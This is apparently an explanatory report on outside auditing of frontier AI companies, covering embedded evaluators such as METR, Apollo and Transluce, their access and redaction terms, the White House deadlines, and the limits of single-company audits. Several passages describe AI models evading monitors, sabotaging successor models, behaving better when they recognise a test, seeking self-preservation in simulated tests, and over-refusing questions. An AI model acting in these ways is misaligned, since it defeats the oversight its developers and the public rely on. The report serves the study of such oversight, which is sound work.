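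The four factors can conflict. A developer may know most about a model's weaknesses but have no control over how a customer uses it, and it is unclear whether knowledge or control should count for more. A duty based on knowledge could also reward a company for keeping poor records, so the law would have to cover what the company should have known, including what it would have found by testing its agent alongside other companies' agents.

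That standard will become stricter as incidents become public. Reed and colleagues explain that legal responsibility for an agent or a tool usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. AISI wrote that it had not anticipated that its agents would use the internet against real people. Anyone who gives a similar agent open internet access after August 2026 will find it much harder to claim that they did not anticipate this.

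## Outside auditors inside competing AI companies

When AISI investigated what Mythos 5 had done in its test, it didn't have detailed information about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both build frontier models (the most capable ones), have since agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices and examine how the models are trained. Six companies have promised the White House that each will hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. Each audit will cover only one company, so the audits may miss problems in the industry as a whole even if all six companies do well.

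### Why evaluators want to be inside

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent organisations test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, they tested its ability to deceive, hack, plan laboratory work and carry out long tasks without supervision.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release come too late. Staff may use a model for months before the public does, and during that time a model that works against its developers could sabotage its successor. The danger depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use the model. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo's business is evaluation, so it would benefit from deeper access, but a test of a finished model can't show what the model did during training.

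### What a full audit would cover

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed a system for this kind of work. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the organisations that now do it. Auditors would check a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. They would cover four kinds of risk:

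- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- models that behave in ways nobody intended
- theft of models or users' data
- social harms, such as addiction to AI

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor takes on trust. At level 1, which was the best practice when the proposal came out, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess one system. At level 2, they see more non-public information and assess the whole company. The proposal recommends level 1 as a starting point for all frontier AI, and level 2 soon for the leading companies. At level 4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

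An audit needs experts in AI evaluation, computer security and corporate governance, and few organisations have all three. The proposal therefore suggests that several auditors form a consortium. A company could show its most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or have an AI system summarise material that no outsider may read.

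Dividing the evidence among auditors can hide a problem. Suppose one auditor learns that training is making a model's written reasoning shorter, and another learns that the company's monitor relies on that reasoning. Neither fact is alarming alone, but together they suggest that the monitor will soon have little reasoning to check. At least one person on the team has to know both. AI summaries can also pass on mistakes in the original records, as when Arslan's AI auditor repeated the agents' false accusations.

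### Has the company left anything out?

An auditor also has to establish that the company hasn't left out anything important. Reading more of what the company has supplied doesn't solve this completeness problem. Suppose one in 1,000 of a company's transcripts shows a model evading its monitor. An auditor who reads 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts has a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if all the cases happened in an internal tool whose logs the company didn't hand over, the auditor will find none, even after reading everything else.

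This can happen even when the company is honest. For example, Anthropic's first search of its own test transcripts missed the January incident.

Auditors can detect some omissions by accounting for something every model needs, such as computing time. If a company's chips ran for 10 million hours in a month and its listed projects used 8.5 million, the auditor can ask what used the rest. If the company rents its chips from a cloud provider, the provider could confirm the total. Comparing these figures could expose an undisclosed training run, but it would not reveal a missing memo or a few hundred missing transcripts. Auditors can also ask staff what they think is missing, if staff feel free to answer.

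### METR at Anthropic, and four evaluators at OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". 春夏冬 (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* ("Anthropic gives six people from the evaluator METR employee-like access, with no veto over published risk analysis"). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, whose assignments Mowshowitz (2026) compared in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two of the four published their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

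| Evaluator | Access | Scope | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk team, but no customer data or legally privileged material, and usually no details of model architecture | Risk levels, incidents and how safeguards work in practice | Needs no approval from Anthropic | Anthropic can remove material in categories set in advance, and decides what belongs in them |
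| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of a model from one large training run, with its outputs and monitoring records | Bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed; a test of the monitors may follow | Publishes independently | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
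| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff on site for six weeks, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | One report, on released models only | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers on site who analyse the inner workings of models | Finding faults during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Some findings as the work goes on | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

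In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that the access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz is glad that the pilot is happening at all and that its partners are credible, but he regards it as a retreat from Altman's promise.

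The ban on publishing results about internal-only models seems the most serious restriction, because harm inside the company is one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, but the public won't. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way.

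Both organisations can, however, disclose these limits. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. METR also keeps the right to state how much access it had at Anthropic. This helps with the completeness problem, because readers can tell whether an evaluator found nothing or couldn't look.

春夏冬 reports that METR is the only partner so far at the highest of Anthropic's three tiers for evaluators. The other evaluators have weaker rights. At the lowest tier, Anthropic chooses what the evaluator sees and has to approve publication.

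### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before it got this access. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests. It found the report's evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had surveyed too few staff and counted one missing answer as a "no".

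Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also agreed with the company's conclusion that the risk was low, this time for August. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or training, and they doubted that the company's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but did neither.

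Anthropic removed much more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be true, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

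Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, shows that a reader of the public documents alone would have missed Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. In August the company said publicly that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

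### The White House's deadlines

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contained four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed in December.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
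| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and its standards don't have to exist until a month later. The standards are internal to each company, so they may differ. If company A requires staff to investigate a warning from a monitor within an hour and company B allows a week, an auditor could correctly report that each follows its own standard.

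### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 invented facts, schemed against their instructions, and followed a developer's instructions over a user's, and whether jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) worked on them. Anthropic put four OpenAI models into simulated high-stakes situations and looked for flattery, help with misuse and attempts at self-preservation.

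Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 in most of these tests, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3. The Claude models also refused up to 70% of the questions in OpenAI's test of how often models invent facts, while OpenAI's models answered more questions and got more of them wrong.

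It is hard to say which company did better on that last test. Suppose two models each get 100 questions, with these invented results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 70 | 5 |
| Correct answers | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 35 |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 33% | 37% |

Model A gives far fewer wrong answers, but it is much less useful and only slightly more reliable when it does answer. Two auditors using different measures could rank the models in opposite orders.

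A fair comparison was also difficult because each company knew its own models much better than the other's. Both also relaxed some of their models' safeguards so that the tests could run, so the results don't describe the products that customers used. But each company ran tests that the other might not have thought of. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that there are too many possible scenarios for one research team to explore alone.

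### If all six companies pass

Auditors' mistakes can combine the way the ten lenders' errors do. If the auditors share methods and blind spots, it is less likely that at least one of the six companies has an undetected problem, but far more likely that all six do. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The audits also cover only the six companies, which do not include Microsoft, Amazon, or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. If stricter safeguards at the six drove criminals to other companies' models, audit results at all six could improve while the amount of crime stayed the same.

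The audits may also miss what customers do with the models. METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, which protects customers' privacy but hides how their systems behave. A customer's agent combines a model with other software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, that better software could make a weak model outperform a stronger one. An auditor who has tested only the model may therefore underestimate what the agent can do.

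Other harms depend on combining several companies' products. A criminal could ask one company's model to find weaknesses in a program, a second to write software that tests them and a third to write an email to the program's users. Each request could look like routine work. An auditor at each company could confirm that its filters stop the requests they should, and nobody would see the whole plan. To detect it, the companies would have to match accounts or share warnings, which would somewhat reduce users' privacy.

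The pace of AI development also depends on all the companies together, because a company that has slowed down has a reason to speed up again if it sees its rivals catching up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described embedded evaluators as the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. To check whether the whole industry had slowed, evaluators would need a common measure of progress. If one company reported computing time and another reported how much faster its researchers worked, evaluators could not combine the reports.

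### Secrets and competition law

An evaluator that works for several competitors could leak one company's secrets to another. Anthropic normally withholds its models' architecture for this reason, and also considers architecture rarely relevant to risk. Hackers could also steal secrets from an evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data in May. It believes they got no sensitive information, but it now holds more secrets.

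Competition law could also be an obstacle. A shared evaluator could end up in RealPage's position if it revealed one AI company's training schedule or release dates to another. An agreement between companies to slow down might be riskier still, because competitors who agree to limit what they supply can break the law even if their motive is safety. An evaluator could reduce the first risk by publishing only safety results and keeping each company's plans from the others. A government order to slow down would probably be legally safer than a private agreement.

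### How independent are the evaluators?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

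Gyges is right about authority, since METR can report a danger but can't order Anthropic to do anything. The claim about independence is harder to assess. METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence and methods in its reviews, which counts against the idea that it is lenient with the company, but it has also agreed each time that the risk was low. Because Anthropic has removed much of the evidence, readers can't fully check whether friendship influenced that judgement.

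Payment is less of a problem in some of these arrangements than in the EU, where platforms pay their own auditors. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI apart from computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic is discussing trials in which METR and other nonprofits would use their own funds. However, it pays the consultancy Accenture, and expects that Anthropic and Accenture will each invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Accenture also makes money by helping businesses use AI. Anthropic would prefer a pooled or public fund in the long run, but neither exists yet. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators.

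### The case for starting with one company

It still makes sense to start with audits of single companies. Some of the worst risks, such as theft of a model or sabotage by one, arise inside a single company, and a single-operator audit is the right tool for them. A company can also let evaluators in now, without waiting for a law or an agreement among competitors.

The methods are immature as well. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make claims about risk that are precise enough to check. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and training may just have taught models to do well on the existing tests. It therefore makes sense to try out methods at one or two companies before imposing them on everyone. But Cotra argues that the field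 can't develop standards from judgements whose evidence is hidden, so Anthropic's redactions hurt the field as well as its own readers.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. Having one evaluator use the same process at all four companies makes them easier to compare than if each had a different auditor and method, although this exercise did not cover customers' use of the models. Repeating it with deeper access may be harder, because Anthropic's agreement keeps the six METR employees' work separate from the rest of METR. The people who know most about Anthropic therefore can't freely discuss their findings with colleagues studying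 OpenAI.
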